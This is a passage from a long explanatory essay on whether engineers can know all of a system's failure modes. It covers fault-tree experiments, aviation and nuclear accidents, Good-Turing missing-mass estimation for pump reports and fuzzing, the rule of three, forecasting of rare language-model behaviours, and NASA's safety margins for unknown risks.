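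Analysts also leave out failures that they know about. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complains that nuclear plants' risk studies assume that ageing causes no damage and that the vessel around the reactor cannot fail. Yet the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had to shut down because the metal in its vessel had become brittle. The analysts chose to exclude these failures, but anyone who reads only the final probability cannot tell what they excluded.

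### What people notice about a missing branch

Teams usually ask reviewers to look for gaps in a list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports a set of experiments that tested how well people do this. The experiments used a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

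Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a version missing three of its six main branches. If the second group had allowed for the missing branches, their estimates for "all other problems" would have risen by the amount the first group assigned to those branches. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The estimates below come from the later account by Slovic and colleagues.

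| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems", full tree | Expected, shortened tree | Actual, shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students in the top row moved only about 16 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. So a reviewer may judge a system to be safer because someone left failure modes off the list.

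By the same arithmetic, the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share, clearly more than the students did, although Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive. The groups were small, with only 13 mechanics seeing the full tree. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports this reading, finding that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree but still did not adjust fully.

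The instructions may explain part of the effect. They called the branches shown "major deficiencies", so participants might reasonably have inferred that anything the researchers left out was minor. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) reports a later experiment that varied how credible the cover story was, to separate this explanation from others. It found that people underestimate the missing causes mainly because those causes don't come to mind, and that uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to makes the error worse.

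The people in these experiments judged lists that someone else had written, and they all knew about ignition trouble. An engineer who writes the list may do better. But if people overlook half the familiar reasons why a car won't start, a reviewer's feeling that nothing is missing is poor evidence that a list is complete.

### When a well-founded belief is wrong

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the aircraft, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died and 65 people were injured. Salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of the aluminium skin and corroded them, which put stress on the rivets and caused fatigue cracks.

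Engineers already knew that some early 737s had imperfect bonding and that their skins could crack. They expected cracks to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. They thought a rupture would be fairly harmless, because Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels bordered by "tear straps". A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so one panel would flap open and release the pressure safely. The designers had allowed for a 40-inch tear across two panels, based on the damage a broken engine blade might do. On Flight 243, small cracks at many rivets joined up, and the tear ran past the straps.

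In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer uses this case to define a new kind of accident, the *epistemic accident*, which happens because engineers hold a belief that is logical and well founded but turns out to be false. He argues that such accidents are unpredictable and unavoidable, because no amount of care guarantees that everything engineers have good reason to believe is true. He expects them more often in highly innovative systems. They are also likely to recur, since other machines may have been designed using the same mistaken belief, but engineers can learn from them.

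In Smithson's terms, the belief about the tear straps was a false conviction rather than unawareness. The designers had anticipated a torn fuselage and planned for it. A completed FMEA could have listed "skin cracks" with the effect "one panel opens and pressure falls". The list would have included the failure but given the wrong consequence, so checking it for missing entries wouldn't have helped.

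Downer's category doesn't cover every surprising failure. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats this as a simple, preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance. Explaining it required no new understanding of metal or air pressure.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a related argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the available evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that tissues throughout a parent's body send particles to the reproductive cells.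 On Stanford's reading, he did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have such *unconceived alternatives* too.

An analyst with a fault tree reasons similarly that the accident can happen only through these branches and each branch is improbable, so the accident is improbable. Stanford's evidence comes from fundamental theories about parts of nature that nobody could observe directly. A pump is easier to understand because people designed it and have a complete list of its parts. But that list doesn't show how glue behaves after years in salt air, or which drugs a plastic tube will absorb. To learn those things, engineers depend on the same kind of inquiry as other scientists.

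### Failures that somebody had foreseen

Other accident researchers think most disasters were foreseeable. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner found that the disasters he studied had always followed warnings that people ignored. The DC-10 airliner is an example. Slovic and colleagues note that its designers had not realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would wreck vital controls. But in 1972 Dan Applegate, an engineer at a subcontractor, warned in a memo that cargo doors would come open in flight and that aircraft would be lost. In 1974 a cargo door came open on a DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

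Even Flight 243 had a warning. A passenger later told investigators that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but hadn't mentioned it. Similarly, Leong and colleagues imagine a safety meeting where a junior engineer suspects that a pilot will be distracted during a test flight but says nothing because he isn't sure it matters. In both cases, someone needed to mention what they had noticed or suspected, rather than develop a better theory of what can fail.

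Charles Perrow, another sociologist, makes the main argument against Turner in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He says small faults, each harmless alone, sometimes combine in ways nobody can predict. His leading example is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A leak tripped valves that supplied cooling water, the backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, while another light led operators to think it had shut. A large plant contains countless trivial faults, and as Downer observes, investigators can tell only in retrospect which ones were significant.

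Whether anyone had foreseen the Three Mile Island accident depends on how specifically one describes it. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that the *Reactor Safety Study* identified small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important contributors to risk, and complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. All three played a part in the accident, so the kinds of failure were on the list, but the particular combination, which included the misplaced tag, was not. A regulator who had acted on the general warning might have prevented the accident without predicting its details.

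These cases give companies a strong reason to collect warnings from mechanics, passengers and junior staff, but they don't show that anyone could have proved a list of failure modes complete. Applegate knew about the cargo door, but neither he nor anyone else could have certified that the DC-10 had no other dangerous flaw. The passenger's report might have kept one aircraft on the ground, but Boeing wouldn't have learned from it that cracks could spread past the tear straps. The evidence is also biased, because investigators search for warnings after a disaster and seldom count similar warnings that came to nothing.

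### How much the missing failures matter

A finite design may have only a few kinds of failure that contribute much to the risk, and an incomplete list could then be good enough. If analysts have found the failures behind 90 per cent of the true risk, their estimate is 10 per cent below the true figure, however many rare failures they have missed. By the Lewis panel's standard of significance, the omissions would matter only if they added up to at least as much risk as everything on the list.

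The electricity industry made a version of this case for reactors. Its research institute, EPRI, had separately reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study*, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were more likely too pessimistic. A factor of four is a modest error for such a rare event. But any limit on the error includes a claim about the accident sequences missing from the study, and that claim needs evidence.

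Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the Lewis panel, dissented on this point. He doubted that analysts of anything as complex as a nuclear plant could be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. He objected that the chance depends on the sum of many known and unknown sequences. Small omissions can add up to a large total, so testing candidates one at a time against a factor of two could miss the problem.

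Civil aviation gives the best reason to think that an incomplete list can be good enough. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the limits of tests and models ought to make near-perfect reliability impossible, yet airliners come remarkably close to it. His account of epistemic accidents suggests part of the explanation. When manufacturers keep to a familiar design, engineers can correct their mistaken beliefs after each accident and apply the lesson to the next aircraft. The builders of a radically new machine have no such history, so their first list of failure modes depends much more on what they happened to think of.

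## The case that undiscovered failures can be bounded without being listed

A hospital group with 500 reports of pump failures can estimate how likely the next report is to describe a new kind of failure, even though it can't say what that kind will be. This probability, called the *missing mass*, is the total probability of all the kinds nobody has seen yet, under a given way of sampling. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimation method to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953.

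### Counting what has turned up once

Suppose the group sorts its 500 reports by type of failure and finds five types that appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing mass is 5 divided by 500, or 1 per cent.

To see why, we can treat each of the 500 reports in turn as if it had arrived last. Its type would have been new if none of the other 499 reports mentioned it. This is true only of the five reports whose types appear once, so the last report would have had a new type in five of the 500 cases.

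The algebra is short. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n independent reports with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

A type is absent from n − 1 reports with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), and it then adds p to the missing mass. So the same sum is the average missing mass after n − 1 reports. This holds for any number of types with any probabilities, so the group doesn't need a list of what it has missed. On average the estimate is slightly too high for n reports, because the last report can reduce the missing mass but not increase it. This average excess is at most 1/n, or 0.2 percentage points here.

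The estimate depends on how the group sorts its reports. If it uses FDA's seven broad categories, each category will probably appear many times, and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every difference in circumstances as a new type, all 500 reports will be unique and the estimate will be 100 per cent. Both figures are correct for the types chosen, but neither helps much in deciding whether the pump is safe.

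The estimate also gives only the total probability of all unseen failures. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the many results about missing mass apply to all unseen events together. A total of one per cent could come from a single failure mode or from a thousand much rarer ones.

### How far off the estimate can be

Five is a small number, and another 500 reports might have contained two singletons or nine. David McAllester, Robert Schapire and Luis Ortiz proved results between 2000 and 2003 that together give a margin of error for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

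1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95 per cent confidence (γ = 0.05), 500 reports give a margin of about 0.23, so the group can say only that the missing mass is below about 24 per cent. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 257,000 reports, more than four times as many as the FDA received about all infusion pumps in five years.

That guarantee is cautious because it has to cover the worst distribution and 95 per cent of samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that Good-Turing's average squared error for the worst distribution is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. With 500 reports, the typical error is then about 3.5 percentage points. No other estimator could do much better, since the worst-case average squared error of any method is at least 0.25/n, or a typical error of 2.2 points. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator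 with less bias than Good-Turing, but Good-Turing's bias was only 0.2 points, and most of the error comes from chance.

### What no estimator can do

An estimate that is off by one percentage point is tolerable if the missing mass is 10 per cent, but useless if it is one in a million. For rare failures, people want an estimate with a small *relative* error, such as one within 10 per cent of the true value. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proved that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution, however much data it has.

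The proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample but have different missing masses. For example, two pumps, A and B, might each have half of their failure reports come from type 1, a quarter from types 2 and 3 together, and the last quarter from a long series of rarer types. Type 2 accounts for 1/16 of pump A's reports and type 3 for 3/16, while pump B has these two shares swapped.

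Suppose the testers of each pump have seen only types 1 and 2, in the same numbers. The missing mass is 7/16 for pump A and 5/16 for pump B. Because the samples are the same, an estimator must give both teams the same answer, and no number is within 10 per cent of both values.

A larger sample makes this mix-up unlikely, but Mossel and Ohannessian continue the pattern through the series of rarer types, so that each doubling of the sample brings a new pair to confuse. They show that the chance of a confusing sample stays above 2 in 10,000 at each of these sample sizes. They made no serious effort to raise that figure, but it is enough to show that the relative error never reliably goes to zero. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof.

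The theorem doesn't affect the margin of McAllester and the others, which limits the absolute error. Testers can also achieve a small relative error if they can assume something about the distribution. Good-Turing's relative error is small when the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning so many rare types of failure that singletons keep accumulating as the sample grows.

Even there, the error can shrink slowly. For distributions that follow a power law, Ayed and colleagues show that the relative error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/2), and that no estimator can do better. Here n is the number of reports, and α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how heavy the tail is. If α is 0.5, the group needs 16 times as many reports to halve the error.

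A tester can also assume a formula for how common each type of failure is. If the types are ranked from most to least common and each is a fixed fraction as common as the one before it, the tester can estimate that fraction from the sample and calculate how common the undiscovered types are. But the tester needs a reason to believe that rare failures follow the formula, and by definition has seen few of them.

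### Testing as the discovery of species

Hospitals can't collect 257,000 failure reports quickly, but a computer can run that many tests in minutes. A *fuzzer* is a program that automatically generates inputs, often at random, and runs other software on them. A tester who has run one for a week without finding a bug would want to know what that result shows about the software.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) pointed out that ecologists have the same problem. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from less than half a hectare of rainforest. They found 6,144 species and then had to estimate what they had missed. In Böhme's framework, each test input corresponds to an animal, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the animal's species. A tester can choose what counts as a species, such as a path through the program's code or a crash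 at a particular place.

Paths are useful because they can be counted even when a campaign has found no failures. If an input that exposes a bug always counts as a new species, the chance that the next input exposes a bug can't exceed the chance that it belongs to a new species. So if a million inputs have produced 20 paths that occurred only once, the estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug is 20 in a million.

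Ecologists can also project what more sampling would reveal. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) estimates the number of undiscovered types as f1²/(2f2), where f1 types have appeared once and f2 have appeared twice. If the hospital group has five of each, the estimate is 2.5 undiscovered types. Their combined probability is 1 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent each. Each would have about a 13.5 per cent chance of not appearing in another 500 reports, so the missing mass should fall to about 0.135 per cent. This projection is optimistic if there are many rarer types, because the formula tends to give a lower limit on the number of undiscovered types.

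Even a rough projection may be better than current practice. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or what risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that such extrapolation has little justification. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because a slightly different load has a slightly different effect. Software is discontinuous, so its response to an untested input can be nothing like its response to similar inputs. Böhme replies that the statistical methods don't assume continuity. A branch that one input in a trillion reaches may do anything, but it adds only one trillionth to the missing mass. This answers Rushby's objection for the average risk,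 but it gives no assurance about any particular untested input.

A harder problem is that many fuzzers create new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code, so the inputs aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. Böhme ran one such fuzzer, AFL, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk for greybox fuzzers, because such a fuzzer becomes more likely to hit a given error as it learns. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk falls to the permitted level, bringing the actual risk down to that level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues propose estimators that account for the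 fuzzer's changing chance of hitting an error. With either kind of estimator, the risk being estimated is the fuzzer's chance of finding an error, which may have little to do with how often users run into it.

The estimate can also be far too high, because one input usually runs many code elements, and some of them always run together. In an example from Lee and Böhme (2025), *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1.

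Their solution is to count the tests that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 3 per cent. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the standard estimator's. A tester relying on the standard estimator would have wasted seven times as much time before deciding to stop.

### An average offered as an upper bound

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) proposed using Good-Turing to decide when to release software. Developers would collect reports from beta testers, who try a product before its general release, until the share of reports whose defect appears in no other report fell below an acceptable risk.

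Other methods estimate how many defects remain, for example from planted faults or the overlap between reviewers. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object that ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. This is a good reason to estimate a probability instead of a count. But they also call their estimate a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average, as their own simulation with 20 equally common defects shows.

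| Reports | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.28% | 27.66% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.09% | 7.65% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

A developer with 25 reports would have underestimated the risk in 47 per cent of samples. The estimate became reliable only after the testers had found almost everything.

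Collecting more reports doesn't always help. In the mathematical argument for the bound, each defect seen once comes from a reservoir of countless defects, each too rare to appear twice. Suppose such a reservoir exists and produces 1 per cent of reports, while all the other defects are common. A sample of 500 will contain five reports from the reservoir on average, but about 44 per cent of the time it will contain fewer, and the "upper bound" will then be below the true 1 per cent. In this idealised case, a developer who saw five defects once each could use the ordinary 95 per cent upper limit for a proportion, which is about 2.1 per cent.

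The estimate can be zero even while defects remain. If a system has two common defects and a third that causes 0.3 per cent of reports, the third will be missing from about 22 per cent of samples of 500. Those samples will almost certainly contain no singletons, so the developer will conclude that no user can encounter a new defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention that developers can add a margin for sampling error, but with 25 reports the margin from the formula above is more than 100 per cent.

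Every draw in the simulation is an encounter with a defect, so an estimate of 1 per cent means that one *failure* in 100 will be of a new type, not that one user in 100 will meet a new type of failure. If the hospital group's 500 failures happened during 100,000 infusions, the five singletons give a 5 in 100,000 risk of a new type of failure per infusion. To calculate that, the group must know how many infusions went well, which FDA's 56,000 adverse event reports don't include.

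People's reporting habits can distort the figure too. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public archives of defects are unsuitable, because most defects appear there once however many people encountered them. They recommend software that automatically records how many users each defect affects. People would then not need to file reports, but the count would miss failures that the software doesn't register, such as key bounce.

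Repairs cause a further difficulty, because fixing one defect can expose others that it blocked. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate covers these hidden defects automatically, since nobody can reach them without first reaching the one that blocks them. That may be true of the software as it stands, but developers usually fix the defects they have found before they release it.

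Suppose 150 of the 500 reports describe a pump that freezes when a nurse opens the drug menu. This defect adds nothing to the 1 per cent estimate, because it appears far more than once. Once the developers fix it, nurses can open the menu and reach a screen that converts units wrongly. This conversion error could affect everyone who used to hit the freeze, which accounted for 30 per cent of the reports. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that each estimate applies only to the version tested. A developer who wants a figure for the repaired version therefore has to test again.

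### When nothing has failed

For many safety-critical systems, testers see no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. So 3,000 infusions without a failure support a 95 per cent upper limit of about one failure per 1,000 infusions.

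This *rule of three* shows why operating experience was weak evidence in the argument over nuclear power. Three hundred reactor-years without a core melt give an upper limit of one in 100 on the chance of a melt per reactor-year. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated that chance at about one in 20,000. Confirming that estimate by operation alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors.

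Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is stricter still, at less than one per billion flight hours. The rule of three then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one unit. Ten thousand units running at once would still need 34 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Even a fleet that had carried passengers for 100 million hours without such a failure would only support a limit 30 times weaker than the target.

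In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what someone with no strong prior opinion should believe after a system has run for some time without failing. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t0 hours without failing has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only one half.

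An assessor who is highly confident before a test can still be highly confident after it, but most of that confidence will have come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini considered such sources, including good development methods, proofs and experience with similar systems, and concluded that none of them could supply the confidence that testing could not for the most demanding targets.

In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which also considered an apparent solution. Suppose separate teams write three programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers can check each program's failure rate in a few months.

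Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can check independence so easily. To show that joint failures occur only once in a billion hours, testers would again have to watch for billions of hours. And in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

These results limit what testing can show about a finished system, but they don't show that the system is unreliable. A pump that has run for 1,000 hours without trouble may be able to run for a billion.

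### Rare behaviour in language models

Companies that release language models have the same problem with large numbers. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 independent test queries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of such answers. At that rate, a billion requests could produce up to 300,000 dangerous answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the probability that a given query produces a target behaviour, to get more information from each query than a pass or a fail. This probability matters because a language model can answer the same query differently each time. Most queries have a tiny probability, and a few have a larger one. The researchers found that the largest probabilities in a set grow predictably as the set gets bigger, so they can extend the trend from a small test to a large deployment.

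The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests used, on behaviours that included seeking power and helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. At that range, a developer would need a million test queries to forecast what happens in a billion.

The method relies on the trend continuing. Mossel and Ohannessian also proved that no method can reliably estimate, for every distribution, the chance that the next value will exceed the largest one so far. Jones and colleagues' success is therefore evidence about the models and behaviours they studied, and a new model might not follow the same trend. A developer also has to choose the target behaviour in advance, so the method can't reveal a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

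In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model open to every possible use can keep producing new failure modes without limit. They expect only a small number within a fixed use, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction with the same tools and standards. They assume that the number of known modes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If it grows as fast as their calibration allows, finding five more modes requires observing about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many.

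The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from published classifications that sort 10,000 to 300,000 failures into 8 to 20 categories. Researchers who choose broad categories will always end up with few of them. Arbuzov and colleagues call logarithmic growth a postulate and say that the direct test, tracking how new failure modes appear within one fixed use, is still missing.

If they are right, the Good-Turing estimate will be reassuring but imprecise. Logarithmic growth at their rate means that after T failures, the next one has a probability of about 1.85/T of revealing a new mode, so the expected number of singletons stays at about 1.85 however many failures the developer collects. The missing mass shrinks towards zero, but the estimate of it depends on whether there happen to be no singletons, or one, or four. A developer could fairly say that unseen modes cause few failures, but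 could not say how few to within a factor of two.

### Future use, recognition and severity

A sample of past use can bound future failures only if future use is similar. An attacker chooses inputs on purpose, so a bound based on ordinary use offers little protection. Uesato and colleagues, for example, found failures far faster with guided search than with random trials.

The developers of Exiv2, a widely used library for image metadata, enrolled it in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, in 2021. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that outside researchers were still finding new vulnerabilities more than three years later, though some of these may have been in newer code. A low rate of discovery by a fuzzer puts a bound only on what that fuzzer, with its usual inputs, is likely to find next.

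Testers must also recognise a failure when it happens. Böhme notes that the statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of vulnerability that the test equipment can detect. A tool that detects memory errors will catch a buffer overflow but may miss a user gaining an administrator's powers. Similarly, three billion hours of flow tests on a pump without a failure would put a very low limit on the rate of flow errors but no limit on the rate of overdoses from key bounce.

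These probabilities also don't account for severity. A missing mass of 1 per cent could consist of misspelt labels or fatal overdoses. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that their estimate treats a crash and a cosmetic glitch alike, and suggest giving more weight to serious defects. A regulator could count only the most serious failures, but there may be too few to support an estimate. Even if the 14 infusion pump recalls in FDA's most serious class were independent draws, the 95 per cent margin for a sample that small would exceed 100 per cent.

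## The case that safety should not depend on knowing every failure mode

A barrier such as the mechanical stop on a drug pump works the same way whatever made the controller set the flow too high. The engineer who fits it has to know that too much of a drug too quickly is harmful, but not why the controller might set the flow too high. Designers can therefore protect people from some failures that nobody has listed.

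### Margins, layers, safe states and staged release

A *safety margin* is the gap between the load a system can bear and the greatest load it should have to bear. If a tube normally carries 1 bar and bursts at 3, a fault would have to triple the pressure to burst it, whether or not anyone had thought of that fault.

*Defence in depth* means putting several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. A pump might have a dose limit in its software, a mechanical stop and a nurse who checks on the patient. An overdose reaches the patient unnoticed only if all three fail.

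A *fail-safe state* is one that a system can switch to when something is wrong, without identifying the fault. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system in which two separate programs control the signals. If the programs disagree, the signals turn red without anyone first having to decide which program is wrong.

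Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A stopped train is usually safe, but a stopped pump can kill a patient who depends on the heart drug it delivers, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Handing control to a person doesn't always work either. As Rueß and Burton point out, an emergency brake has to act faster than a driver can.

*Staged release* limits how many people an unknown fault can harm. Suppose a new pump has a fault that harms one patient in every 1,000 infusions. If hospitals everywhere adopt the pump at once, the fault could harm 1,000 people in the first million infusions. If the maker supplies one hospital first and waits for 3,000 infusions, the fault has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing (by the rule of three) and will harm three people on average. This works only if somebody notices the harm, and it does little about faults that develop slowly, such as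 a plastic that cracks after five years.

Monitoring can also detect failures that hurt nobody. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends counting near misses because they can reveal a new failure mode before it does damage. Designers can define a margin around each known hazard and fit sensors that detect when the system enters that margin.

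Those sensors would not detect some near misses. In Dietterich's example, a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear. The car measures more than two metres, so it records no problem. He proposes software that works out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put, but warns that no method can be guaranteed to detect everything new.

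### The control rods at South Texas

On 18 December 1995, an electrical fault shut down a reactor running at full power at the South Texas nuclear plant. All 57 control rods should have dropped to the bottom of the core to stop the chain reaction, but three stopped a few inches short. Investigators found that radiation had made fuel assemblies of a new design prone to buckling. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2022), in *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis*, use the incident as an example of a failure mode that nobody had anticipated.

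The rods had passed their usual test after the last refuelling. But that test timed their fall only until they began to brake near the bottom, so it couldn't reveal a rod that stopped later.

The reactor stayed shut down because the designers had given the rods more stopping power than needed, and the last few inches of travel added very little. The margin therefore covered a fault that nobody had listed. But nobody had sized the margin for this fault, and the next unlisted one could be larger.

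Wortman and colleagues argue that engineers cannot calculate the probability of an undiscovered failure mode because they have no information to calculate it from. They conclude that regulators should require margins and defence in depth whatever the calculated risk. Engineers would still have to decide how big the margins should be.

### NASA's margin for risks outside the model

NASA's analysts calculate the chance of losing a crew largely from scenarios they have listed, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did for core melts. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett propose a margin for the risks this calculation misses, either because nobody has thought of the scenario ("unknown") or because engineers know about it but take it too lightly ("underappreciated"). They note that space programmes routinely hold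 reserves for cost and weight but were not required to hold one for the probability of an accident.

Their method starts from a safety threshold, the highest tolerable probability of loss from all causes when the system first flies. They then use the history of similar systems to estimate a ratio r, the missing risk divided by the calculated risk. The calculated risk must be no higher than

threshold / (1 + r)

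If the threshold is 1 in 100 and r is 4, the calculated risk can be at most 1 in 500, which leaves a margin of 4 in 500. The table gives simplified versions of their suggested ratios and the resulting limits for a threshold of 1 in 100.

| Ratio r | Type of system | Main evidence | Highest calculated risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses already, and the risk has levelled off | Several launchers after 125 flights | 1 in 100 |
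| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta rocket, first 75 flights | 1 in 200 |
| About 2 | Between the rows above and below | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights | 1 in 300 |
| About 4 | New or stretched technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Space Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 500 |
| Up to 9 | New or greatly stretched technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,000 |

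The Shuttle's record shows how wrong a risk estimate can be. In 1982, one contractor used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. Analysts later reviewed the whole programme, using everything NASA had learned from it, and estimated that the risk on the first flight had been 1 in 12. At that level of risk, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is only about one in eight. The first 24 flights did succeed, which made NASA overconfident, and the 25th ended in the Challenger disaster of January 1986.

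Benjamin and colleagues then removed the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents from the model. By comparing the two versions, they estimated that the actual risk just before the 25th flight was about five times the figure a detailed analysis would have given at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the corresponding figure.

NASA knew before the accidents that the O-rings sealing the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but it underestimated both dangers. The Shuttle's record is therefore better evidence for a safety margin against misjudged risks than for one against risks nobody has imagined.

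Benjamin and colleagues find a similar factor in nuclear power. By the end of 2012, three accidents had melted reactor cores in 15,080 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate. But three is a small number, and if the study's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of three or more such accidents. The study also covered only American reactors, which differ greatly from the one at Chernobyl.

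This approach partly answers Wortman and colleagues. A new rocket's design may contain no information about its undiscovered faults, but the early failures of other rockets give some idea of how much designers tend to miss. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the new rocket resembles the old ones, and the ratios in the table come from only a handful of programmes.

The method also assumes that missing risk shrinks in step with calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues argue that many repairs have broad effects. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle's surface in orbit for foam damage, and those inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

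They accept that a narrow repair has no such effect. Suppose the calculated risk is 2 in 1,000 and the missing risk is 8 in 1,000. A narrow repair that halves the calculated risk leaves a total of 9 in 1,000, but an analyst who still assumes the missing risk is four times the calculated risk will estimate a total of 5 in 1,000. A team under pressure to meet a threshold could therefore appear to make large gains by fixing listed faults one at a time.

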